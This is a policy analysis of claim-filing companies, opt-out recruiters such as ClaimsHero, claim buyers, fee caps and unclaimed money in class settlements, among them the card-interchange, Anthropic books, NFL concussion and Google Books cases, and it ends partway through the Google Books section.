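Settlement Recovery Group (SRG) charged merchants 35% of their settlement payments and gave half of its fee to Premier Enterprises, a call-centre company that found clients for it. Premier called itself the "Merchant Claim Center". In recorded messages, it warned merchants of a deadline that didn't exist and offered a "simple form" that was really a contract with SRG. Premier contacted about a million merchants and signed up 4,200, or one in 240. If each had later received $700, Premier's half of the fees would have come to about $515,000, so the campaign could have paid well despite the low sign-up rate.

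After class counsel complained, SRG cancelled these contracts and told the merchants that they could reinstate them. Of the 4,200, only 120 expressed interest, and none had signed again by the hearing two months later. The low response is strong evidence that few of the merchants had knowingly chosen to pay 35%, though inertia explains some of it, since they had to act to get their contracts back.

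SRG argued that it was not responsible because its written agreement allowed Premier only to make introductions. Gleeson held SRG responsible for Premier's statements because of how the companies had acted. SRG had countersigned thousands of contracts obtained with Premier's misleading form and had passed complaints back to Premier without investigating them. Gleeson permanently banned Premier from the settlement but did not ban SRG, partly to encourage other companies to correct their mistakes as quickly as SRG had.

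Large companies can be fooled too. United Airlines alleged that it hired Spectrum after being warned that essential data was about to disappear, and that it later learned the data was safe. Gleeson found that Spectrum and three other filers had deceived merchants in their marketing, but not badly enough to justify a ban.

### The second settlement

An appeals court overturned the 2013 deal in 2016, and the parties agreed to a replacement of about $5.5 billion in 2018. The administrator sent claim forms to about 18.6 million merchants. By May 2025, 685 filers with at least ten clients each said that together they represented 991,665 tax identification numbers, according to Payments Dive, a trade news site. Payments Dive later reported that merchants had filed 1.47 million claims by mid-2026, so these filers may have handled up to two-thirds of them. The share is probably lower, because two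 companies can list the same merchant and some listed merchants may never have claimed.

Even with so many filers, the number of claims was only about 8% of the number of forms sent. A large filing industry therefore doesn't guarantee high take-up, though the rate might have been lower without one.

The first distribution paid $418.9 million on roughly 599,000 claims, an average of about $700. A merchant who received the average payment and had agreed to a 35% fee would owe $245. If signing a pre-filled form takes 15 minutes, the merchant has paid $980 an hour for help. Larger merchants receive larger payments, so a percentage fee costs them more for the same form.

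Filers also created disputes. For about 13,000 of the 2.12 million registered tax numbers (under 1%), more than one party told the administrator that it had authority to act for the business. These merchants have to settle who represents them before they are paid.

Misconduct also continued. In July 2024, the law firm Milberg agreed to pay the administrator $25,000 after filing more than 115 fraudulent documents in which it claimed to represent businesses. It blamed a "problematic third-party referral source", much as SRG had blamed Premier a decade earlier. The payment was at most $217 per document. A filer that charged a 25% fee on a $700 claim and faced only that penalty would profit from false filings unless the administrator caught about 45% of them. A law firm also risks its reputation and its licence, so Milberg had more to lose than $25,000. A referral company that can close and reopen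 under another name may risk little more than the payment.

In May 2026, a judge sanctioned another law firm, Betz & Baril, and its referral partner ClickFunds for misleading merchants and ordered them to tell their clients (Konnath, 2026, *Firm Sanctioned For Misleading Merchants In Swipe-Fee Case*).

### When the filer invents its clients

Alpha Plus Recovery looked like an institutional recovery service. Its three principals set it up in 2014 and filed claims with funds that compensate investors for securities fraud, saying that its corporate clients had bought shares covered by the settlements. The three men controlled those clients, which had bought none of the shares, according to the IRS's *New Jersey man convicted of $40m securities claims fraud* (2022). The men forged brokerage records to support the claims.

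The SEC (2021), the US markets regulator, put the theft at at least $40 million from about 400 funds, an average of $100,000 each. The IRS puts the total at more than $43 million between 2014 and 2021. A jury convicted one of the men, Joseph Cammarata, in October 2022, and the other two pleaded guilty.

The scheme lasted because Alpha Plus filed claims the way administrators expect, in batches for companies and with documents attached, and an administrator had no routine reason to contact the clients. Stricter document rules would have caught only poor forgeries. KCC, a claims administrator, eventually discovered the fraud and rejected the claims, according to Justia's *USA v. Cammarata* (2025). An administrator could guard against such fraud by checking the client independently, for example by confirming a sample of trades with the broker named on the records.

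Returning the money was also difficult. The trial court ordered $31.2 million in restitution, payable to the claims administrators. On appeal, Cammarata's lawyer argued that the administrators had lost nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Hears Challenges to $31 Million Restitution Order* (2024). The losses fell on investors spread across hundreds of funds, each of whom had received slightly too little. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court, upheld all of the trial court's rulings except the order on forfeiture, which covers assets the government confiscates, and sent that order back.

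In a creator scheme with a closed list, the equivalent would be an agency that claims real books for missing owners who never hired it.

### Telling claimants that filing is free

After the first wave of complaints, Gleeson required filers to include a standard statement in their solicitations, and later in their contracts. Filers had to tell merchants that claim forms were not yet available, that they didn't need a filer, that the administrator and class counsel would help for free, and where to find the official website. He also planned to have the administrator send a second notice to every merchant for whom a company had filed, asking whether the merchant had been misled.

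Filers objected to the phrase "no cost" because the fund pays the administrator and the lawyers. But the fund pays them whether or not a merchant hires a filer, so a merchant who accepts the administrator's or lawyers' help instead saves the filer's whole fee.

The statement helps a merchant who reads the contract, and it makes later deception easier to prove. It does less when a trusted body has already recommended the filer. In January 2025, AGD, a professional association, told its clients in *Time Is Running Out to Register. Check Out MCAG* (2025) that it had selected MCAG to help them. The Milberg, ClickFunds and Pacific Travel cases came long after Gleeson's order, so disclosure evidently did not stop misleading sales. Pacific Travel, a small filer, took money from 80 merchants although it had no authority to file claims.

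The second notice is more promising because it reaches the people who signed. Gleeson had used a stronger version in the earlier Visa and Mastercard case in 2006, when he let merchants cancel their contracts with Spectrum if they swore that its misleading marketing had persuaded them to sign. Class counsel and Spectrum later asked him to let Spectrum contest each cancellation in court, and he refused. Few merchants would have gone to court to escape a fee of a few hundred dollars.

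### Making each claimant attest

In *Lopez v. Apple*, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its voice assistant, Siri, had recorded private conversations. Users could claim up to $20 each for up to five devices, according to Consumer Reports. For each device, they had to attest under penalty of perjury that they had owned it and enabled Siri on it, according to Axios' *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement* (2025).

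ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that advertises "We Handle the Claims", submitted claims in bulk to the $95 million Apple Siri settlement. The administrator did not accept them, and on 13 June 2025 Judge Jeffrey White refused a ClaimsHero client's request to order it to. This account comes from *Motion for Order Limiting Third Party's Communications with Class Members* (2025), by class counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic, who were then fighting ClaimsHero's campaign to recruit opt-outs from the Anthropic settlement. They say the Siri claims process required people to submit and attest to their own claims to prevent fraud, confusion and extra costs. The court approved the Siri settlement that October, according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*.

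The rule doesn't ban filers, but it removes most of the service a consumer app sells. A user with five devices could receive at most $100, so a 25% fee would earn the app at most $25. That can be profitable if the app uploads 10,000 claims at once, but not if it has to guide each user through the official form, with the user doing nearly all the work.

Attestation also restores some of the knowledge lost in bulk filing, because the person who signs knows whether they owned the device. It would not have stopped Alpha Plus, whose principals were willing to forge brokerage records. It can exclude honest people who need someone else to file for them, such as an elderly heir with limited English. Alsup's rule that class members in the Anthropic settlement sign personally can work alongside publishers' bulk claims if an identifiable officer signs for the catalogue and takes responsibility for it.

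### Capping fees and licensing companies

Canada capped lawyers' fees in its Indian Residential Schools settlement, which took effect in 2007 and compensated former students of boarding schools for Indigenous children. In claims for abuse, the government added 15% to each award towards legal costs, and a lawyer could charge no more than 30% of the award in total. On a $100,000 award, the lawyer could collect up to $30,000 before tax, of which the survivor paid at most $15,000. An adjudicator could review the fee and reduce it.

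The cap covered only lawyers, so others charged survivors separately. Form-fillers took their own percentage for helping with the application. Lenders advanced money at high interest against expected awards, although the settlement agreement barred survivors from signing their awards over to anyone. In 2012, the Supreme Court of British Columbia removed a Calgary lawyer and his firm from the process over their dealings with a form-filling company and lenders. In 2014, a Manitoba court ruled against form-fillers' percentage contracts. A cap therefore has to cover the total a claimant pays everyone involved in the claim, including interest on any advance.

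Britain first regulated claims companies by licensing them. Under the Compensation Act 2006, companies that handled claims for a fee needed official authorisation. Their largest market was payment protection insurance, which banks had mis-sold alongside loans. Customers could complain to the bank, and then to an ombudsman, for free. Yet the National Audit Office estimated in 2016 that licensed claims companies had received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion, or 17% to 23%, of the £22.2 billion paid in compensation from April 2011 to November 2015.

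Licensing lets a regulator shut down a dishonest company without waiting for a judge to review each settlement. It does little to limit fees unless the licence caps them, and customers may take a licence as a sign of official approval. Britain's Financial Guidance and Claims Act 2018 capped fees on payment protection claims at 20% before tax. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which began regulating the industry in 2019, later set a sliding scale for other financial claims. The maximum is 30% before tax for compensation below £1,500, and the percentage falls as compensation rises.

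A cap prevents the highest fees, but companies may charge the maximum as standard. The cap is also the same however much work a claim takes. On £700 of compensation, a 30% fee plus value added tax comes to £252, whether the company traces a lost contract or forwards a standard letter. A creator scheme could set a low flat fee for claims on listed works with agreed ownership, and allow a percentage fee only where the company shows that it found a missing owner or won a dispute.

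### Paying claimants directly and offering free help

If the money goes to the filer first, the client may never learn how much the fund paid. An administrator can prevent this by paying claimants directly and showing them the full amount. The filer then has to send a bill, which the client can question. Direct payment would also expose an agency that claimed for authors who had never hired it, if the administrator used contact details from its own records. Direct payment would not have stopped Alpha Plus, which controlled its clients. Nor would it have helped Pacific Travel's merchants, because the company charged them fees unrelated to what they were expected to recover.

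When a scheme pays claimants directly, honest filers have to collect their own fees. Collecting $175 from each of several thousand clients is expensive, so some filers would turn down small claims or demand money in advance. The scheme could let an administrator deduct the fee and send it to the filer, but only if the fee is within the cap and the claimant has confirmed it.

The administrators of the interchange and Anthropic settlements help claimants for free, which lets them compete with filing companies on price, but claimants have to know about the help and be able to use it. In the Pacific Travel case, a magistrate judge recommended refunds, along with letters in English and Vietnamese explaining that the administrator would help for free. Some of the merchants had probably paid for help in a language they understood. An administrator can provide help in claimants' languages itself,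 or pay community groups and authors' associations a fixed amount to do so. A fixed payment gives these groups no reason to submit doubtful claims.

### Leaving nothing to file

When a scheme pays people without a claim form, filing companies lose the simplest service they sell. The interchange settlement came close to this, because the administrator could calculate most claims from Visa's data. But each merchant still had to return a signed form, and filers charged up to 35% for helping with that one step. If the administrator had simply sent cheques to merchants whose details were current, filers would have had much less to sell.

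Britain's FCA took this approach in October 2025, when it proposed a scheme to compensate motor finance customers. Their car dealers had often received commission from lenders without properly disclosing it. Lenders would review the cases of customers who had already complained and write to the others to invite them to take part. The FCA estimated an average payment of about £700 and told customers that they did not need a claims company or a law firm.

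Automatic payment depends on good records. Businesses close, change hands and change tax numbers, and in the interchange case some merchants' transactions were missing from the Visa data. Another 12,414 merchants were still settling their sales figures in mid-2026. According to the Payment Card Interchange Fee Settlement (2026) website, a second distribution, due in September, covered only a defined group of claims because others were not yet ready to be paid.

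If a creator scheme automatically paid the owners it had verified, filers would be left mainly with difficult cases, such as a novelist's estate with three possible heirs and a publisher that no longer exists.

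## Recruiters of opt-outs and buyers of claims

Recruiters of opt-outs offer authors a lawsuit instead of the settlement payment, in exchange for a share of any money it recovers. Claim buyers offer authors cash now in exchange for the payment later. An author with a strong case may do better in court, and an author who needs the rent this month may sensibly sell a payment due next year. But both offers are dangerous for authors who don't know what they are giving up.

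### ClaimsHero's "Start claim" page

ClaimsHero, whose bulk claims the administrator of the Apple Siri settlement had refused, operates in Arizona, where non-lawyers can own law firms. In late October 2025, it began advertising to authors on Instagram and Facebook. Paid influencers invited them to "see if you're eligible to file a claim". The ads led to a page with a "Start claim" button, a "max claim" of up to $150,000 and an estimate that the form would take three minutes. Authors who completed the sign-up authorised ClaimsHero to opt them out of the Anthropic settlement.

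On 3 November, the class lawyers asked ClaimsHero to take the page down. ClaimsHero changed the button to "Opt Out Today" the same day, but it still led to a form for starting a "claim application". The next day, the lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Order Limiting Third Party’s Communications* (2025) in the Bartz case, asking Judge Alsup to order ClaimsHero to delete the page and name everyone who had signed up, and to let the lawyers send those people a correction. They argued that authors were especially easy to mislead at that point because the administrator had not yet sent out individual notices.

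ClaimsHero (2025) replied that the first version of its page had mentioned opting out five times, starting in the first sentence. The sign-up form made people click twice to confirm that they wanted to leave the settlement, and the contract began with the same statement. ClaimsHero admitted that one graphic, with the words "claim your share in minutes", came from the part of its business that files claims. Only six class members had signed before it changed the page. All six swore that ClaimsHero had not misled them and that they still wanted to opt out.

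The clicks and the contract make it unlikely that many people signed without any idea what they were doing. The six declarations are weaker evidence about the ads, because they come only from people who finished signing up and stayed. An author who abandoned the form halfway might have believed they had filed a claim, and nobody has counted those people.

At a hearing on 13 November, Alsup called the campaign "a fraud of immense proportions", according to *Judge Alsup blasts ClaimsHero attempt to trick class authors* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He suspected that ClaimsHero planned to collect enough opt-outs to press Anthropic for a "sweeter deal". He said this would be extortion and that he would refer it to federal prosecutors.

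The judge gave ClaimsHero 48 hours to correct its page. It had to disclose that it had never litigated in a state or federal court, that another law firm would handle any lawsuit, and that he had ruled for Anthropic on fair use in training. It also had to stop using the word "claims" misleadingly and remove Anthropic's logo. He considered the missing information about ClaimsHero's experience the most misleading part of the page.

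The six clients and ClaimsHero's chief executive were called to testify at a second hearing on 25 November. ClaimsHero would take 40% of any recovery, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *At 4-hour hearing Judge Alsup rebukes ClaimsHero for “bait-and-switch” pitch* (2025). Alsup ordered the firm to warn prospective clients that they could end up with nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams ‘Hold-Up Artist’ in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025). He let it keep recruiting under these conditions. He doubted that it would ever sue, and told its lawyer that anyone who recruited opt-outs on the promise of a lawsuit and then backed out should be disbarred.

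This outcome was close to ClaimsHero's fallback proposal to require specific changes to its page. Its brief cited several cases in which US courts had found messages to class members misleading but still refused to ban further contact, because the First Amendment protects lawyers' advertising.

It also quoted a federal appeals court's observation that outside lawyers are well placed to explain why a settlement is too low, while class counsel has every reason to want it approved. The maximum fee for the class lawyers in this settlement was $375 million at the time. That incentive is a good reason to let critics of a settlement reach its members, though it doesn't excuse a misleading button.

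### The official website had no opt-out button

A week after the first ClaimsHero hearing, Alsup criticised the class lawyers in the Northern District of California's *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025), finding that their whole process was "steered toward submitting claims and steered away from opting out".

The settlement website had a prominent "File a Claim" button but no opt-out button, and the lawyers had not provided the electronic opt-out form they had promised. A summary of the next steps mentioned the fairness hearing and any appeals but not the option to opt out. Authors could also reach the claim form through a direct link, and Alsup thought some of them would probably never realise they could opt out.

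The draft email notice was also slanted toward claims. It gave recipients a number for filing a claim before it greeted them by name, and it had a button for claims but none for opt-outs. In an order two days earlier, Alsup had pointed out that the notice asked for more details from people leaving the settlement than from people rejoining it, although the settlement agreement treated them alike.

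By this time, about 18,000 class members had filed claims covering some 60,000 books, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The administrator had not yet sent anyone an individual notice. The official process had therefore reached far more people than ClaimsHero's six clients. The likely harm to each person was smaller, because authors who pressed "File a Claim" did file one, and most of them probably wanted to. However, some of them lost the chance to consider suing.

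Alsup ordered the lawyers to disable the claim form immediately. Before restoring it, they had to make filing a claim and opting out "equal in dignity". If one had a button, the other needed one nearby, and if the claim form was pre-filled with an author's details, the opt-out form had to be too. Authors also had to see all four options (claim, opt out, object or do nothing) and their consequences before any button. He reasoned that people who click on the option they expect to like become reluctant to go back and reconsider.

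An easier opt-out form also makes a recruiter's work easier, and in this settlement one owner's opt-out removes the book for all its owners. Writer Beware reported that Bloomsbury expected about $21 million for its half of the payments on 14,087 titles, or about $1,500 a title. An author who spends three minutes opting out costs the publisher that sum. The settlement agreement barred mass opt-outs, and Alsup required each class member to sign an opt-out personally, which guarded against careless or unauthorised ones. ClaimsHero's online form therefore could not remove anyone by itself.

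### When opting out is worth more

$3,000 is 2% of the $150,000 maximum per work that US law allows for wilful infringement. The six authors who later sued through ClaimsHero's partner firms argued that such settlements resolve claims for "pennies on the dollar". Whether an author should have opted out depends on the chance of winning, the likely award, the lawyers' fee and how long the case would take.

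Let *S* be the settlement payment, *p* the chance of winning, *A* the award, *s* the lawyers' share, *r* the yearly interest rate and *t* the wait in years. On average, opting out pays more when

*p* × *A* × (1 − *s*) > *S* × (1 + *r*)^*t*.

The settlement will probably pay about $3,200 a book in total. Under ClaimsHero's contract, the lawyers take 35% plus expenses, according to Writer Beware, whose author has seen the contract. With a three-year wait and 5% interest, *p* × *A* must exceed about $5,700, before expenses, for opting out to be worth more than the settlement.

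| Chance of winning | Award needed to match the settlement |
|---|---|
| 90% | $6,300 |
| 50% | $11,400 |
| 25% | $22,800 |
| 10% | $57,000 |

If a jury were certain to award $150,000 to a winner, a 4% chance of winning would be enough. The chance was probably much better, because Alsup had already called the piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", a phrase ClaimsHero quoted. The main uncertainty is the size of the award. The legal minimum is normally $750 a work, or $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing. Writer Beware notes that courts tend not to award anything near the maximum in infringement cases. Anthropic settled before any jury could set an amount.

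Authors who opted out may benefit from being few. Alsup had written of "ruinous" damages when millions of books were at stake, which gave both sides a reason to settle for much less. But the 1,802 opted-out books could cost Anthropic at most about $270 million in statutory damages, so a jury could award these authors far more than $3,000 a book without threatening the company.

So opting out was a defensible gamble for an author who could afford to lose $3,200 and had a lawyer ready to sue. It was a poor choice for anyone who thought $150,000 was the likely result, or who needed the money soon. If a few awards were large enough, opting out could pay more on average than staying in, even if most of those who tried it got nothing.

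### The lawsuits that followed

In December 2025, ClaimsHero's partner firms sued Anthropic and several other AI companies on behalf of six ClaimsHero clients, the journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors. The firms joined six individual claims in one case instead of filing a class action, so that a jury would set damages for each author. According to Writer Beware, by July 2026 the court had separated most of the other companies from the case and combined it with other lawsuits against Anthropic.

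Daniel Benjamin Gilbert sued Anthropic in May 2026 over a book that Wiley published. His contract lets him sue at his own expense and keep the whole recovery if Wiley declines his request to pursue an infringement. He gave Wiley 30 days and received no answer in that time. Wiley later said it had filed a settlement claim, which Gilbert's opt-out had made moot. If the court accepts his reading of the contract, authors with similar contracts who opted out could keep the publisher's half of an award as well as their own, though they gave up only their own half of the settlement payment, about $1,600. With a 50% chance of winning and a 35% fee, they would need an award of only about $5,700 to justify opting out.

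In June 2026, 100 authors, estates and publishers brought *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, which also names chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Benjamin Mann. Each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial. Some had opted out on time, and others were asking the court to let them opt out late. Writer Beware says that, as far as it knows, ClaimsHero had no part in this case, so most of the authors who opted out and then sued apparently did so without it.

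ClaimsHero was still recruiting in March 2026, using the public Works List to find authors, according to Writer Beware's *Deadline Approaching to File a Claim in the Anthropic Settlement*. The resulting confusion led class counsel to ask for a statement on the settlement website that the firm had no connection with the settlement. Victoria Strauss, the blog's author, received at least seven emails from ClaimsHero between February and April.

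By July, ClaimsHero's page advertised damages of "up to $750k per work". According to a footnote, this assumed that an author would win the maximum of $150,000 from each of five defendants. The lawyers' fee alone, at 35%, would then be $262,500.

In October 2026, ClaimsHero's recruiting led to four more group lawsuits, all against Meta, with more than 200 individual plaintiffs. ClaimsHero says it has signed up more than 1,500 authors. Unlike the authors it approached in 2025, these clients have no certain payment to lose, because the Anthropic settlement releases claims only against Anthropic and authors can take that payment and still sue Meta. The remaining questions are whether the fee is fair and whether the clients understand the odds. Writer Beware calls group lawsuits of this kind an untested way to recover money for copyright infringement.

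### Selling a claim weeks before payment

On 4 September 2026, a firm calling itself Phoenix Trade Finance emailed an author in the settlement and offered to buy their claim for up to $1,500 a book. The firm said it would pay on signing, then "assume the risk and wait for any recovery". Links in the email led to the website of VL Capital Management, which buys claims in bankruptcies and similar cases. Writer Beware published the message after several authors reported similar emails.

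Phoenix's email was more open than ClaimsHero's first ads. Phoenix said that it had no connection with the court, that authors did not need to sell to be paid, and that they could read about the settlement on the official website. It did not mention the expected payment or its date. The judge had approved the settlement more than six weeks earlier, so most of the risk Phoenix offered to take on had already gone. Authors received the first instalment 80 days after the email.

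The cost of accepting depends on how much of the book the seller owns. The table uses the expected total of about $3,200 a book.

| Seller and price | Payment if the seller waits | Amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner, sells for $1,500 | $3,200 | $1,700 (53%) |
| Half owner, sells for $1,500 | $1,600 | $100 (6%) |
| Half owner, sells for $750 | $1,600 | $850 (53%) |

A sole owner who accepted $1,500 would have given up a first instalment of about $2,204 in November. That instalment alone makes the sale as expensive as a loan at more than 200% a year, and the buyer would also collect the rest. For a half owner, $1,500 would have been close to a fair price, but a buyer would have little reason to pay it. Phoenix's offer included the words "up to" and a condition about "due diligence", so Phoenix could offer less once it knew the seller's share.

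Selling could make sense for an author whose claim was disputed. If the author had an even chance of receiving the full $3,200, the claim would be worth about $1,600 on average, and $1,500 in cash would remove the risk and the wait. But a buyer who checked the claim would see the dispute and offer less. The authors most likely to receive the full $1,500 were therefore those with undisputed claims to the whole payment, who had the most to lose by selling.

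### Cash advances to NFL players

US courts have dealt with the sale of settlement payments on a much larger scale. In 2015, a judge approved a settlement between the National Football League and about 200,000 class members over brain injuries from concussions. Awards for retired players with a qualifying diagnosis could reach $5 million, but the first payments went out only in mid-2017. In the meantime, hundreds of class members signed over part of their future awards to dozens of funding companies in exchange for cash. The cost of this funding varied widely between contracts.

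The settlement agreement barred players from assigning their claims to anyone else. In December 2017, Judge Anita Brody ruled in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Explanation and Order* (2017) that all agreements attempting to do so were void. She reasoned that anyone who qualified for an award was by definition cognitively impaired, and that the funders knew this. She allowed funders to recover the cash they had advanced if they gave up all other rights under the contract. The administrator would deduct that amount from the player's award and return it to the funder.

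The Third Circuit overturned part of this ruling in *In re National Football League Players' Concussion Injury Litigation* (2019). It agreed that the funders could not collect directly from the administrator, but held that Brody had gone too far in cancelling the contracts entirely, including terms that only entitled a funder to money after the player had received it. The law firm Carlton Fields' summary, *Third Circuit Finds Class Members' Cash Advance Agreements May Fall Short*, explains that an agreement that falls short of a true assignment may not break the ban.

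Suppose a player received $50,000 in return for $100,000 of his award. Under Brody's order, he would repay the $50,000 and keep the rest of the $100,000. Under the appeals court's ruling, the administrator pays him in full, but the funder can then pursue him for $100,000 unless another law makes the contract unenforceable. Such laws may apply. A federal agency and New York's attorney general had already sued one of the funders for deceptive lending. Courthouse News' *Lenders Who Bought Into NFL Concussion Settlement Score Reversal* reported that it was unclear whether the lenders would ever collect.

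The players needed more protection than most authors do because they were ill and waiting for larger sums. Their case also shows that banning assignment keeps the administrator from paying a buyer but doesn't necessarily free the seller from a private debt.

Such a ban may also be harder to enforce for books. A funder argued that New York's commercial code overrides bans on assigning settlement money. Brody rejected this partly because the code exempts compensation for injuries. That exemption probably would not cover a payment for copied books.

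### Rules for recruiters and buyers

Someone with no stake in the result should approve a scheme's notices before they go out. The judge did this in the Anthropic settlement and found problems that the lawyers who wrote the notices had missed or preferred to leave in. A licensing scheme has no judge, so its operator would need an outside reviewer. The notice should present the choices together, with their consequences, and make each equally easy to carry out.

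Recruiters should have to show the certain payment from a settlement beside the uncertain return from a lawsuit. An honest ad to authors in 2025 would have said that they could expect about $3,000 from the settlement, that a lawsuit might bring more or nothing, that the lawyers would keep 40%, and that opting out would remove the book from the settlement for its other owners too. It would also have named the firm that would go to court, so that authors could check its record before signing, as Alsup advised.

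A cooling-off period gives authors time to find out what they agreed to. Authors who opted out of the Anthropic settlement could change their minds for a few weeks after the opt-out deadline. A similar right for people who sell claims needs a time limit. If sellers could cancel until the day of payment, nearly all would do so once the money was certain, and nobody would buy claims. A fairer period might be 14 days, starting when the administrator tells the seller how much the claim should pay and when. A seller who cancels would return the buyer's cash, as in Brody's order.

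Paying only the verified owner stops a buyer from redirecting the money, but the author may still owe the buyer, so a scheme also needs a limit on what buyers can charge. This probably requires legislation, since the scheme's own terms don't bind buyers. One approach is to treat the purchase as a loan and cap the interest. At a cap of 30% a year, an 80-day advance of $1,500 would cost the author about $99. Some buyers would stop offering advances at that price, which would hurt authors who need cash urgently or whose claims are in dispute. A higher limit for disputed claims would leave their owners some choice.

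The cheapest way to protect claimants is to inform them early. If the administrator had written to every claimant at the start of September with the likely payment and the month it would arrive, a sole owner would have known that $1,500 was less than half of what they would receive by waiting.

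## The people who run the fund, and unclaimed money

Like outside recruiters and claim buyers, the class lawyers, administrators and collecting societies who run a scheme have their own interests. Creators rarely get to choose who runs it. In the Anthropic settlement, fees and running costs may take up to $122 million, or about $272 for each claimed book.

### What the class lawyers earned

In US class actions, the lawyers usually work unpaid until they win or settle, then ask the judge for a fee out of the fund. The federal appeals court that covers California treats 25% of the fund as the normal fee, and the Anthropic agreement let the lawyers ask for up to that amount. The lawyers first asked for 20%, then lowered their request to 12.5%. Judge Martínez-Olguín considered even 12.5% a windfall and instead awarded 3.75 times the value of their hours, which was $27.1 million.

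The table spreads each fee over the lawyers' 34,382 hours and over the 449,731 claimed books.

| Fee | Share of fund | Multiple of billed time | Per hour | Per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million, first request | 20% | 11.1 | $8,726 | $667 |
| $187.5 million, second request | 12.5% | 6.9 | $5,453 | $417 |
| $101.6 million, awarded | 6.8% | 3.75 | $2,954 | $226 |

A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to fight for a larger fund, since at 12.5% each extra $100 million would have brought them $12.5 million. But a fund also grows with the number of works, and suing over 480,000 books takes far less than 480 times the work of suing over 1,000. Hourly pay avoids that windfall but rewards slow cases. The multiplier corrects for this only roughly, because lawyers don't learn its size until after they have settled.

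The same percentage can be reasonable in another case. A judge awarded lawyers 20% of a $1.976 billion settlement for college athletes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this was reportedly 3.3 or 3.4 times the value of the lawyers' time, so their time must have been worth roughly $118 million, more than four times as much as the Anthropic lawyers' time.

More than a third of the hours that the class's lawyers reported in the Anthropic case were a forecast of work up to February 2027. Lawyers who forecast their own hours have a reason to guess high, so the judge is holding back 10% of the fee, about $10.2 million, until they file a final accounting. If they work less than they forecast, she can keep some or all of that money for the class. The accounting must also list claimants' recurring complaints and explain how the lawyers and the administrator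 resolved them.

At the first settlement hearing, the lawyers promised Alsup that they would collect their fee in step with payments to class members, but the agreement ties the fee to Anthropic's payments into the fund. For the first distribution, Class Counsel calculated 70% of the fee because Anthropic had deposited 70% of the money. They expected to receive about $64 million after the holdback, an amount that did not depend on how many books were stuck in dispute. A fee tied to the number of books paid for would have given the lawyers a stake in clearing the disputes.

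Few people had a reason to challenge the lawyers' fee, and eight objected. The agreement allowed Anthropic to challenge it, but the company pays the same total whatever the lawyers receive. The judge awarded less than the lawyers first requested, which gained an author with half the rights in one book about $220. That is enough to justify writing to the judge but not hiring a lawyer. Without a sceptical judge, the lawyers would probably have received much more.

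Lawyers whom the court had not appointed also wanted to be paid, but the judge awarded them nothing and refused to refund the $340,000 they had put towards costs. *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (Cader, 2026) reports that two firms that publishers had brought in, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, appealed just before the August 2026 deadline. A third firm, Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, appealed separately. Cader notes that the first two firms said they would focus on fees but worded their notice as an appeal against the whole judgment.

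An appeal against the settlement itself would have delayed everyone's money, but under the agreement a dispute over fees does not. Anthropic and the class lawyers agreed that both appeals concerned only fees, so the payments went ahead. The class lawyers said that if the appeals required a reserve, Anthropic's last $450 million could cover it, so authors bear some of the risk of a dispute between lawyers.

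### What the administrator earns

The administrator, JND, estimated its costs at about $15 million, which is 1% of the fund, or $25 for each potential owner it wrote to. Administering a settlement over a data breach at the insurer Anthem cost $23 million, or 20% of a $115 million fund. Costs depend mainly on how many people the administrator deals with, so a scheme that pays photographers $5 each would spend a far larger share on administration than one that pays $3,000 a book.

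The way a scheme pays its administrator also affects the service. Under a fixed price, each phone call and hand-checked correction reduces the administrator's profit, but claimants most needed those services in autumn 2026. A price per claim rewards the administrator for processing more claims, including false ones. At $2 a claim, the 6.5 million claims in the Grande Cosmetics settlement would have cost $13 million, twice the size of the fund. A better contract would pay a fixed sum for routine work and a separate rate for each dispute the administrator resolves.

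The judge set aside $18.22 million for future costs, including those of JND and the special master. The lawyers can't spend any of it without her approval. They have to itemise the costs, explain them and show that they are in line with those in other settlements.

### Who gains when owners stay missing

Unclaimed money is the share of a fund owed for works whose owners haven't been found or haven't come forward. Whoever eventually receives it gains each time a search for an owner fails.

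Suppose a $3,000 payment is waiting for a missing author, and a search that costs $100 has a 20% chance of finding them. The search is worth $600 on average to the author, six times its cost. But if unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, the search costs them $700 on average, including the $100 spent on it. A board made up of those claimants would vote against the search even if it were free, because they would still lose $600 on average. In general, a search that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q* is worth making for an owner owed *v* when *q* × *v* is greater than *c*, but the other claimants always lose *q* × *v* + *c* on average.

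In the Anthropic settlement, the claimed books share the whole fund. About 30,900 listed books had neither a claim nor an opt-out at the final count. If their owners had claimed, every other claimed book would have received about $200 less. Their absence in effect moved about $89 million to the other rightsholders, and a publisher with half the rights in 10,000 claimed books gains roughly $1 million from it. More than 170 publishers supplied contact details, and these gains don't mean that publishers hid anyone. But a party that profits from missing records should not have sole responsibility for completing them.

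This conflict also arises over late claims. By September 2026, a few owners who had missed the deadline had asked to claim anyway, and the lawyers were preparing to submit their requests to the judge. Admitting one more book reduces the payment for each of the others by less than a cent. Since Anthropic pays in instalments, the judge could give late claimants their full share from the final payment without asking anyone to return money.

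If money remains after the payments, for instance because people don't cash their cheques, the administrator will divide it among the class again unless the sums are too small. A remainder of $2 million would come to about $4.45 a book, which might not justify another round of cheques. The rest would then go to charity with the judge's approval, a practice US lawyers call cy pres.

If unclaimed money goes to charity, other claimants no longer gain when owners aren't found, but whoever chooses the charity gains influence. In an $8.5 million privacy settlement with Google, class members received nothing, and more than $5 million was to go to six organisations, some of which Google had supported before. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to the deal but sent the case back in 2019 without deciding whether such settlements are allowed.

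### Google Books and its registry

An earlier book settlement would have continually produced unclaimed money. Google had scanned millions of library books without asking the owners, and authors and publishers sued. Under a deal announced in 2008, Google would have paid at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. It could have sold access to out-of-print books unless their owners objected, giving the owners 63% of the income. Google would also have paid $34.5 million to set up a Book Rights Registry, run by equal numbers of authors and publishers, to find owners and pay them.

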